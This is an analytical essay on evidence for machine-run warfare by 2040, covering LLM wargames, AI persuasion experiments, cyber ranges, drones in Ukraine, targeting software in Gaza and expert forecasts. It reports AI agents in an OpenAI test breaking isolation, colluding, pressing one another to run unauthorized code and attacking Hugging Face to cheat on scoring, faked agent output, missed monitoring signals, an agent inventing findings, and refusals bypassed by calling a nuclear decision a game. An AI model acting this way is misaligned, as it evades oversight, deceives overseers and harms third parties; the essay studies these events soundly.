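The lack of real consequences is a problem for all these studies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests nine models in a game where only one side has nuclear weapons and launching them wins. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

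So a model's moves in a wargame may be poor evidence of what it would recommend in a real crisis. The same result also shows that refusals are a weak safeguard, since a military user could describe a real decision as a game. Rivera and colleagues avoided the word "simulation" and told their models that their actions would have real consequences. Nobody knows how much a model's behaviour depends on whether such a statement is believable.

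The list of options also matters. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares people and models in a crisis over Taiwan. In one round, the list offered military operations against China, but the recorded choices for the United States included sending ships through the Taiwan Strait and holding exercises with allies. These moves are much milder than those common in Payne's tournament, though one round is weak evidence.

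In all of these experiments, the model makes the decisions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more modest use, in which headquarters staff give a model data on Russian troop movements and ask it to suggest ways to deter an attack. A commander could reject a bad suggestion, but Rivera and colleagues worry that busy commanders would come to approve suggestions with little thought, leaving the model in charge in practice. To test this, researchers would have to give real officers good and bad advice from a model and record how often they followed it.

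### Whether a model's reasons explain its moves

Payne's models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning. On each turn, a model had to assess the situation and predict its opponent's next move before choosing its own. The reasoning therefore can't be a justification for a move the model had already written down. It still might not have caused the choice, since a model could be disposed to escalate regardless of what it writes first.

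A stronger test would change the written reasoning and check whether the move changed too, as interpretability researchers do when they replace one concept inside a model with another. Payne instead compares the models' stated reasons with their moves, and the evidence is mixed. Claude wrote about stopping short of all-out nuclear war, and it always did. But on one turn it wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks" of escalation and then threatened to destroy the enemy's cities. GPT-5.2 often accurately described how its restraint was making it lose, but remained restrained.

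Some of the models' reasoning may just repeat their instructions. Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", which Payne compares to President Nixon's "madman" strategy. But the briefing had already described the leader Gemini was playing as unpredictable, cunning and fond of dramatic gestures.

The accident rule makes the models' reasons even easier to misread. GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes and described the attack as "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident rule escalated it, and the game recorded a full nuclear war that turn. Some of Payne's footnotes list the final result as the model's choice, which makes an accurate description look like a lie. Investigators of a real incident would face the same difficulty if their records didn't separate what a system ordered from what happened.

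### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

The persuasion experiments compare AI systems with people, use large samples and have a measurable outcome. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

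The human persuaders had strong incentives. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
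| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 debaters practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily be chance.

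AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed. It replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made AI write at roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Slowing it down also cut the checkable factual claims it made in each conversation from about 37 to 12. Groups that made more claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell when a claim was false.

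This result supports a limited version of the prediction that machines will outperform people in conflict. AI beat the experts at a skill that people value, but researchers could identify the probable reason, which was that it provided a lot of information quickly. The AI didn't need to make arguments that people couldn't understand.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. This shows that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say they think, although giving away part of an unexpected pound is an easy decision.

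### From one conversation to a whole population

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them re-rated the policies five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Still, any effect on opinions so long after a 14-minute chat is notable.

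A rough calculation shows why reach matters. If a hostile state persuaded one adult in ten to have such a conversation, and those people responded as the participants did, average opinion across the country would move by about 1.3 points at first, falling to 0.2 points after several months. A shift of 1.3 points just before a close vote might change the result, but it would be unlikely to make a country stop fighting.

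Getting one adult in ten to take part would also be difficult. The participants were paid volunteers, whereas people in a country at war might ignore a stranger's messages or lose access to the platform that carries them. Even if they answered, persuading them to accept an occupation or desert from an army would probably be harder than changing someone's view of a British policy proposal. The Taliban's campaign before the fall of Kabul relied partly on personal visits, and its messages came from a force that was visibly winning. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only persuasion by strangers, and they note that messages from people the recipient already knows can be unusually effective.

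Some of these limits could also mean that the study underestimates how persuasive AI can be. An AI system could talk to the same person every day for months, and nobody knows whether the effects would accumulate. Whoever controls a popular chatbot also wouldn't need to recruit an audience, because people already use it for other reasons. But a government under attack could use the same technology to answer hostile claims. None of these experiments had two AI systems compete to persuade the same person, which would model wartime propaganda more closely.

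### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well advanced AI systems can attack computers on simulated networks called cyber ranges. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. An AI agent has to get in, move between machines and copy sensitive data from a protected database. The full attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and the agent's score depends on how many milestones it reaches.

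The length of the attack makes this a harder test than a set of separate exercises. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of completing each step, and no retries, would finish all 32 only about 19 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it would finish about 72 per cent of the time. Agents can often retry a failed step, so these figures aren't predictions, but they show how a small gain in reliability can turn frequent failure into frequent success. A partial score is therefore easy to misinterpret. An agent that reaches eight of the nine milestones hasn't stolen the data, but a slightly better successor may be able to.

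The results are also imprecise because each model gets only five runs. By the usual statistical standard, a model that fails all five could still have a true success rate as high as about 45 per cent, and one that succeeds in all five could have a rate as low as 55 per cent. Results also depend on how much computing the testers allow, since a model that fails with a low limit may succeed with a higher one. The runs on this range use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process.

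Most differences between a defended live network and a range make the live network harder to attack. The designers of a range build in a route to the target, whereas an attacker on a real network doesn't know whether one exists. Security staff may notice a failed attempt and disconnect the machine, change the passwords or watch to see what the intruder does next. A score based on milestones doesn't measure stealth, so a noisy agent can do as well as a stealthy one. Real networks also change during an attack as staff install updates and replace equipment.

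The range may be harder than reality in other respects. Many organizations are badly defended, and an attacker who doesn't care which company it robs can try thousands and choose the easiest. But a military attacker usually needs to reach a particular enemy system and disable it at a particular time. Copying a database is closer to espionage than to that kind of attack. Real intrusions are better evidence of what AI can do against live defences, but their conditions aren't controlled, so researchers can't use them to compare models in the same way.

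### From separate tasks to a whole war

These experiments show that machines can already do some of the tasks involved in conflict. Language models can play through a long simulated crisis and produce plausible strategic arguments, though nobody has shown that their decisions are good. They can also persuade strangers by text better than skilled people, at least for a while. The cyber range measures how much of a long network attack an agent can carry out without human help.

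In each experiment, the researchers had already decided to give the task to a machine and had left out almost everything else that happens in a war, such as moving fuel, holding a town or explaining losses to a parliament. The results are therefore relevant to what armed forces could delegate by 2040, but they don't measure how much they will delegate or whether conflict as a whole is becoming digital. Artillery and infantry could still decide a war even if one side automated all its propaganda and network attacks. To measure how digital conflict is becoming, researchers would need figures from actual wars, such as the share of damage caused by cyber attacks.

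## What present wars and real incidents show

How digital a war is depends on what one counts. Remotely piloted drones now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, so that war would be about three-quarters digital if every weapon steered over a data link counted. The figure would be close to zero if one counted only damage to data and computer networks, since the drones kill with explosives. A single percentage would not show which definition was used, so it is better to measure several things separately.

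### Four separate measures

The 2040 prediction is mainly about who or what makes the decisions in a war, but it also implies claims about the weapons, the targets and the people at risk. Each of these needs its own measure.

| Question | What to count | What would suggest a machine-run war |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Strikes whose target no person individually approved, as a share of all strikes | The share is high and rising |
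| What does the damage? | Casualties and destroyed equipment, by type of weapon | Uncrewed weapons cause nearly all of it |
| What do attackers aim at? | Attacks on networks and data compared with attacks on people and things, weighted by how long the target stays out of action | Networks account for most of the lost time |
| Where do people die? | Deaths by place, and soldiers lost for each machine lost | Machines are lost in place of soldiers |

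A war can score high on one measure and low on another. An army might let software choose every target and then drop ordinary bombs on them, or it might fight only with robots and have a person approve each shot. In Ukraine, regular public figures exist only for how much of the fighting robots do, and one of the warring sides produces most of them.

### How much of the killing drones do in Ukraine

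When Russia began its full-scale invasion in 2022, artillery caused about 80 per cent of casualties, according to Euromaidan Press. Drones have since overtaken it. The Straits Times' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* cites an estimate by the French Institute of International Relations that drones' share rose from under 10 per cent in 2022 to as much as 80 per cent in 2025. Latvia's intelligence service puts the share at 70 to 80 per cent on both sides, according to Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible*. Both estimates come from outside the warring countries, but Latvia supports Ukraine and both probably rely partly on Ukrainian data.

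Ukraine's own figures are less consistent. Dagens' *Even Russia now seems to acknowledge* reports that drones inflicted 96 per cent of Russian casualties in March 2026. Burke (2026) cites a Ukrainian defence source's figure of 97.8 per cent in *August in Ukraine*, an account of a visit to Kyiv and Lviv. But in September the share was only about 70 per cent, or 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded, according to General Staff figures in Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026).

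The number of drone casualties was nearly the same in both months, at almost 34,000 in March. If both totals used the same method, casualties from all other weapons, such as artillery, mines and rifles, must have risen nearly tenfold in half a year, from about 1,400 to about 13,500. That is hard to believe. The totals probably come from different counts, and the one for March may include only filmed casualties.

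Semafor's *Drones are Ukraine's deadliest tool* points out that drones record their kills on camera while artillery casualties are largely invisible to analysts, so video evidence favours drones. Ukraine's defence ministry says that it has video of every drone hit it counts and that a government technology agency verifies each one. That is more evidence than armies usually offer for such claims. But units earn points for verified hits, which they can exchange for more drones and other equipment, so they have a reason to film as much as possible and to claim any doubtful case. A drone could also get the credit for killing a man who was already dying from a shell wound.

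Counts of drone strikes measure how active drone units are, not their military effect. The ministry's monthly figures in UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck* (2026) rise by more than 60 per cent, from about 157,000 verified hits in March to 256,000 in September, while the monthly number of soldiers killed or seriously wounded by drones fell slightly. The extra hits may have been on other targets, which range from air defence systems to motorcycles, or the ministry may have become better at recording hits.

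### How much the drones decide

Most of these drones have a pilot. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, a Vietnamese report from January 2026, found that drones under full human control still caused most of the casualties. The typical weapon is a small first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers into the target using video from its camera.

Jamming is the main reason for giving such drones some autonomy. Both sides transmit radio noise that cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last seconds of an attack. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* describes the usual remedy, called target lock. A person finds a target and marks it on the screen, and the drone's software keeps it in view and steers towards it even if the link fails. In Zweibelson's terms, a human is in the loop for target selection and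 out of it for the final approach. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies lessons from the fighting for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that all systems now on the battlefield largely keep a human in the loop.

VTC News describes an attack that shows what target lock adds to a drone. Jamming had brought down the ordinary drones that two pilots sent to hit a warehouse used by a Russian drone crew. A third pilot locked a drone called the Bumblebee onto the building and handed over control, and it hit the wall after losing contact with him. Nobody knows whether it hurt anyone. According to the manufacturer's documents, the Bumblebee had made more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, but that count doesn't show how many hit their targets or would have failed under human control.

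Armies can counter jamming without making drones autonomous. Ukraine has also refined its use of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, according to Forces News. Radio jammers can't block the signal in the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The cable reduces the drone's range and freedom of movement, and armies may choose between cables and autonomy mostly on cost.

People have less control over drones at longer range. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to the target area, where it searches for and identifies the target by itself. The operator has approved an area and a kind of target, but it is debatable whether anyone has approved the particular strike. Any count of unapproved strikes would need a rule for such cases. The expert thinks operators will remain necessary in the short and medium term, because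 a drone sent 200 kilometres alone might make an error on the way and endanger civilians or its own side.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). He has access to better information than outside analysts, but his country is at war and wants weapons and money from its allies, so his warning is weak evidence about the date.

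### Guns, tanks and soldiers

Drones have changed how other troops fight. By September 2026 the zone in which they could hit almost anything that moved had reached 20 kilometres, and Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults. A Ukrainian tank commander told The Straits Times that his tank now stays hidden under netting near the front and serves as a fixed gun.

Even so, analysts and senior officers on the eastern front told Burke that drones still play a supporting role for ground troops and armoured vehicles. Darkness, bad weather and jamming limit when small drones can fly, and many fail to explode or never reach their target. One officer said that "artillery works all the time". Some experts told Burke that a modern tank can survive ten to twenty hits. Altman (2026) similarly concludes in *The Evolving Role Of Ukraine's Artillery In The Age Of Drones* that artillery still has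 a critical role, although drones have replaced it as the dominant weapon.

These opinions are consistent with the casualty figures. If drones can kill anyone who crosses open ground, they will cause most of the losses, but an army that wants to hold a village still has to put people in it. The share of casualties caused by drones is therefore a good measure of their killing power but a poor measure of how much they help an army gain or hold ground. The Latvian service concluded that drones make the war more dynamic locally but make a strategic breakthrough by either side less likely.

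The war also causes heavy human losses. A NATO official quoted in Lidovky.cz's *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (2026) put Russian losses since the start of 2026 at 455,000 killed and wounded, against about 415,000 new recruits. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine* (2026) reports a claim by Ukraine's General Staff that Russia lost 2,580 soldiers, 1,559 drones and five ground robots on a single day in November, but notes that nobody has independently verified the numbers. Ground robots carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, and they completed more than 7,000 missions in January 2026. But if the claim is even roughly right, Russia lost several hundred soldiers for every ground robot that day, so machines are still far from replacing soldiers on the ground.

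### Cyber attacks on Ukraine

Attacks on computer networks have had much less effect on the war. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, examined the war's first months in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022). He concluded that disruptive cyber attacks may have helped the initial invasion modestly and did negligible damage afterwards. The most important attack disabled satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border.

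The largest later cyber attack on civilians hit Kyivstar, Ukraine's biggest mobile operator, in December 2023. About 24 million customers lost service, and the company restored most of it within days. Repair time explains much of the difference between cyber attacks and bombing. Engineers can often restore a wiped computer from a backup, but a power station may need months to replace a large transformer destroyed by a missile.

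Bateman's study is four years old, and AI agents have become much better at attacking networks since then, as the tests on simulated networks show. Hacking is also used for spying as well as disruption. Stolen plans or locations might help an artillery battery hit its target, and the casualty figures would then attribute the harm only to the shelling. Such spying probably has more military value than the disruptive attacks, but the countries that know its value keep it secret.

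### Choosing targets in Gaza

In Gaza, the Israeli military used software to help choose targets, then attacked them largely with conventional weapons. The main account comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine about a system called Lavender. They told him that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, and that officers often took about 20 seconds to approve a person for bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. They also said the military knew from a sample that about one in ten of the people marked had little or no connection to armed groups.

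The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously and outsiders can't inspect the system, so the public evidence consists of their testimony and a belligerent's denial. The six accounts are credible because they are detailed and agree with each other, but they don't show how often the 20-second approval happened.

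If the officers are right, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 200 hours, or 26 eight-hour working days. A person would formally have been in the loop for every strike but would have had almost no influence on the choice. At the sample's error rate, the list would have wrongly included about 3,700 people. Any measure of whether people or machines decide therefore needs to include how long reviewers take and how often they reject a recommendation.

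By the end of November 2025, the health ministry in Hamas-run Gaza had counted more than 70,000 deaths. The count doesn't separate fighters from civilians or show which deaths followed from a software recommendation. New software apparently influenced the choice of targets in Gaza, but the weapons were of older kinds. The war in Ukraine does involve a new kind of weapon, and people choose most of its targets. Neither war combines new weapons with targeting software in the way the 2040 prediction requires.

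The 2026 conflict between the United States and Iran adds little evidence on whether people or programs make decisions in war. Iran has attacked American forces with ballistic missiles and explosive drones since 28 February, and Burke cites commercial satellite images that show extensive damage to US bases across the Middle East. Outsiders can check these images, which makes them better evidence than either side's claims, but the images can't show whether an officer or a program selected the targets.

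### Influence campaigns in the field

The case for cognitive warfare depends on a different kind of evidence, since its effects should appear in what people believe and do. NATO's *Cognitive Warfare*, a report by the alliance's chief scientist, says that hostile states use propaganda and deception to change how citizens of member countries see events and behave. It cites some experts who think this interference already affects behaviour significantly while staying below the threshold of armed conflict. Its evidence is mostly about activity, such as the 20 research projects NATO has started on the subject, with more than 200 experts from 26 countries. The report does not measure how many people's minds any campaign changed.

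Part of the difficulty is the definition. NATO says that cognitive warfare can aim to alter behaviour "without necessarily knowing the outcome of the behavioural change", and need not target a specific audience or objective. That may describe some campaigns accurately, but it leaves an analyst with no intended result to compare with what happened, so almost any quarrel in a democracy could be counted as a successful attack. Fourteen of the 20 projects are classified, and some of those may contain better data.

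The best-studied campaign was aimed at Americans around the 2016 election by Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake accounts. Facebook estimated that 126 million people might have seen its posts. That figure counted anyone who had at least one of the posts in their feed, whether or not they read it, and the posts made up about one in 23,000 items in users' feeds. US prosecutors put the wider operation's monthly budget at more than $1.25 million by September 2016. The audience and budget figures measure the scale of the effort, not its effects.

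Gregory Eady and colleagues linked the Twitter feeds of nearly 1,500 Americans to surveys they answered before and during the campaign. The 2023 study, published in *Nature Communications*, found that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposure to the Russian accounts, and that these users were mostly committed Republicans. It found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. Christopher Bail and colleagues followed 1,239 Twitter users in late 2017 and likewise found no substantial effect on six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. They also found that the people who interacted most with the Russian accounts already held strong views.

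These studies can't rule out a small effect, which might still matter in a close election. They also didn't measure indirect effects, such as those of journalists repeating a false story, and they predate chatbots that can argue with each person individually. The controlled experiments on AI persuasion suggest that such conversations change opinions, though most of the change fades within months. No field study as good as Eady's yet exists for a wartime campaign that uses these chatbots.

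Spending and reach remain popular measures of a campaign because they are easy to collect and because large numbers benefit everyone involved. They help the contractor running the campaign impress its client, and they help an agency that fights such campaigns argue for a budget.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by software

Two incidents since 2025 show AI systems acting against real networks. People directed the first, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and describes in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Anthropic's own coding agent to attack about 30 organizations, and the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The targets included government agencies,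 technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025).

The figure of 80 to 90 per cent measures the agent's share of the labour. It is weak evidence of control, because people can direct an operation while doing little of the work, as a general does when planning a battle. People picked the targets and, by Anthropic's account, stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. The agent also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results. Zweibelson would describe these people as on the loop.

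Nearly all public information about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which reconstructed it from the activity of the accounts involved. Those records show what the attackers asked the agent to do and how it responded, but much less about what the attackers did with other tools or with the stolen data. Anthropic has an interest in appearing vigilant and in showing how capable its product is, although admitting that spies used the product is also embarrassing.

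### The attack on Hugging Face

The second incident, which no person directed, happened in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange messages and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. It calls the episode evidence that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

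Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents took part in the exchange and about 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. The agents had no grievance against Hugging Face and no political aim, which is an important difference from war. The attack didn't improve their scores, because they were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't have.

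The investigators could explain all this because the agents had left a record in words. They obtained more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. There was so much material that they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable too. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained output that the agents had faked, though only in small and easily noticed tests. OpenAI set the period under review and could redact non-public information. It didn't pay for the investigation, but it gave the investigators free use of its models.

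Nobody followed the agents' activity as it happened. Over five days, they sent a message or file about every six seconds. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to go ahead and set a deadline of six minutes. To intervene, a supervisor would have had to find that exchange among thousands of others within those six minutes. OpenAI's security team received an alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

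Speed was only part of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages for one another, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know what this meant. Much of the agents' reasoning was in plain, if clumsy, English, and a faster monitoring system or a better-informed manager might have stopped them without having to understand an alien mind. The incident is therefore good evidence for the mildest sense of "beyond understanding", in which the people responsible can't keep up with events, but it gives little support to the stronger senses.

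### Early machine war, or new tools in old wars

This evidence can be read to mean that a machine-run form of war has begun. Drones went from causing a small share of the casualties in Ukraine to causing most of them in about three years, and jamming gives both armies a reason to make those drones more independent. In Gaza, human approval may sometimes have been little more than a formality. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of AI agents divided up an attack among themselves without orders. Drones that mark their own targets could also come quickly, because a drone that can follow a target marked by its pilot might need only new software. Armies could install that software far faster than they can replace tanks or aircraft.

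The other reading is that armies are adding digital tools to wars that remain physical and political. In Ukraine, people still choose most targets, soldiers still hold the ground, and cyber attacks have decided very little. Latvia's intelligence service thinks the war's outcome depends mostly on Western weapons and political support. People, not programs, also decide what losses to accept. Lidovky.cz quotes NATO's view that Moscow accepts increasing losses for shrinking gains.

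The second reading describes the wars of 2026 better. The first is mainly a forecast, and its most direct test would be the share of strikes that nobody individually approved, which isn't public for any of these wars. Recruitment is a rough substitute. If machines were taking over the fighting, armies should need fewer soldiers, but in 2026 Russia couldn't recruit enough people to replace its losses. The need for soldiers could fall if ground robots become cheap and reliable enough to hold a position. Even the side with the most successful drones still uses infantry for that.

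## Expert surveys, forecasting platforms and military studies of 2040

Government planners chose 2040 because it is a round number about twenty years ahead, and they were not estimating when anything would happen. Some writers took the year from surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do what people do, but small changes in the question moved the researchers' answers by decades.

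### A date for planners

The US National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the intelligence agencies, publishes a report called *Global Trends* about every four years. The 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*, describes five possible worlds, including one with a revival of democracy and one with a global food crisis. It doesn't predict which of the five will come about.

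*Warfighting 2040*, the paper behind NATO's work on cognitive warfare, also has its target year in its title. Armed forces look this far ahead partly because a ship or aircraft they order now may still be in service in the 2040s. Keith Dear lists similar studies in *Exploring the Future Operating Environment* (2024). The Australian army, the British defence ministry and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff all looked at 2035, the European Defence Agency looked beyond 2040, and a US Army command covered 2035 to 2050. These years are all multiples of five, which suggests that the planners picked convenient dates rather than working out when particular technologies would arrive.

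The US Army's interest in 2030 to 2040 has a similar origin. General James Rainey, the head of Army Futures Command, asked students at the Army War College how the integration of people and machines would change warfighting in that decade. *Beyond DOTMLPF-P* (Frazier, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) is the students' answer, and its subtitle refers to a new paradigm "by 2040". The appearance of the same year on several official covers shows only how far ahead the agencies were looking, and is not evidence that many of them independently expect a turning point then.

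### What AI researchers said

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an early survey source for the date, reports answers that experts gave in 2012 and 2013. The median expert gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2075. The term meant a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Zweibelson's ranges beginning in 2040 and 2075 rest on such results, but the question did not mention a loss of human understanding or rule by superintelligent entities.

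AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run much larger surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the October 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part, 15 per cent of those invited. All had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts asked them about human-level machine intelligence, which it called "high-level" and said would exist when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It told participants to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

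Each participant gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 10 per cent in 2027 and 50 per cent in 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 36 per cent by 2040.

A different group of participants forecast when machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the years in which the average forecast reached 50 per cent in each round of the survey.

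| Survey taken in | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or come very close to it. Yet in 2023 respondents put the chance for occupations at only 10 per cent by 2037, which implies about 12 per cent by 2040, a third of the figure for tasks.

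Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's work may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not, so the later date for occupations might be the more considered one. But naming the hardest job to automate may also lead people to give it too much weight and overestimate the delay.

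The form of the answer also made a large difference. Half the participants received probabilities and supplied years, and the other half received years and supplied probabilities. Those who supplied years gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, by 2040, while those who supplied probabilities gave it the same chance within 34 years, by 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers, so a writer could get 2040 from the same survey by using only the first group's.

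The participants also doubted that machines would go quickly from matching people to far surpassing them. Their median estimate was a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty years. On those figures, even if machines reached human level in 2038, they would probably not become superintelligent by 2040.

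AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 but published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. The respondents' date of 2042 implies a chance of a little below half by 2040. The answers predate the AI models of 2025 and 2026, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals that AI Impacts sampled.

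The change between rounds is probably more informative than any single date, since the wording stayed much the same. The forecast date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT. Participants from the two conferences that AI Impacts had used in 2022 gave answers similar to everyone else's, so the new sample doesn't explain the change. But a group that revises its date by 13 years in about 14 months didn't know much about the date to begin with. Only 7.6 per cent of the 2023 participants said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. That makes it less likely that enthusiasts dominated the survey, but it also means that most participants answered a hard question without much prior thought.

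### Panels, crowds and specialists

Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common term for AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. If forecasters assume that AGI will arrive, the dates they give can be earlier than they would be without that assumption. Suppose an expert gives an 80 per cent chance that AGI will arrive before 2100 and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance that it will arrive by 2050. The expert's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is then 40 per cent (half of 80), and the chance by 2040 is lower still.

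The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts about AI. According to the corrected version of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's description of the panel, the average expert thinks that 23 per cent of panelists will choose a scenario of "rapid" progress as the closest match to AI in 2030. The institute had earlier left out this wording and presented the figure as a 23 per cent probability of rapid progress, which it corrected after criticism. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow could still answer 23 per cent if they expected about a quarter of the panel to choose the "rapid" scenario.

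The institute chose 2040 as the year for some of the panel's questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that the median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by then. Electricity arguably met that description, so the forecast does not imply that AI will surpass human intelligence. The review also reports wide disagreement about whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. In 2025, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent and another quarter put it at 30 per cent.

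Forecasters who follow AI closely tend to give earlier dates than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys. Grace and colleagues report that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and revise a forecast, fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. It has since stopped falling. In July 2026 the site gave October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which has to pass only a short list of tests. In September 2024, Dear reported a date of 2027 for weakly general AI and wrote that such forecasts were getting nearer, but that date has since moved later, despite rapid gains on benchmarks.

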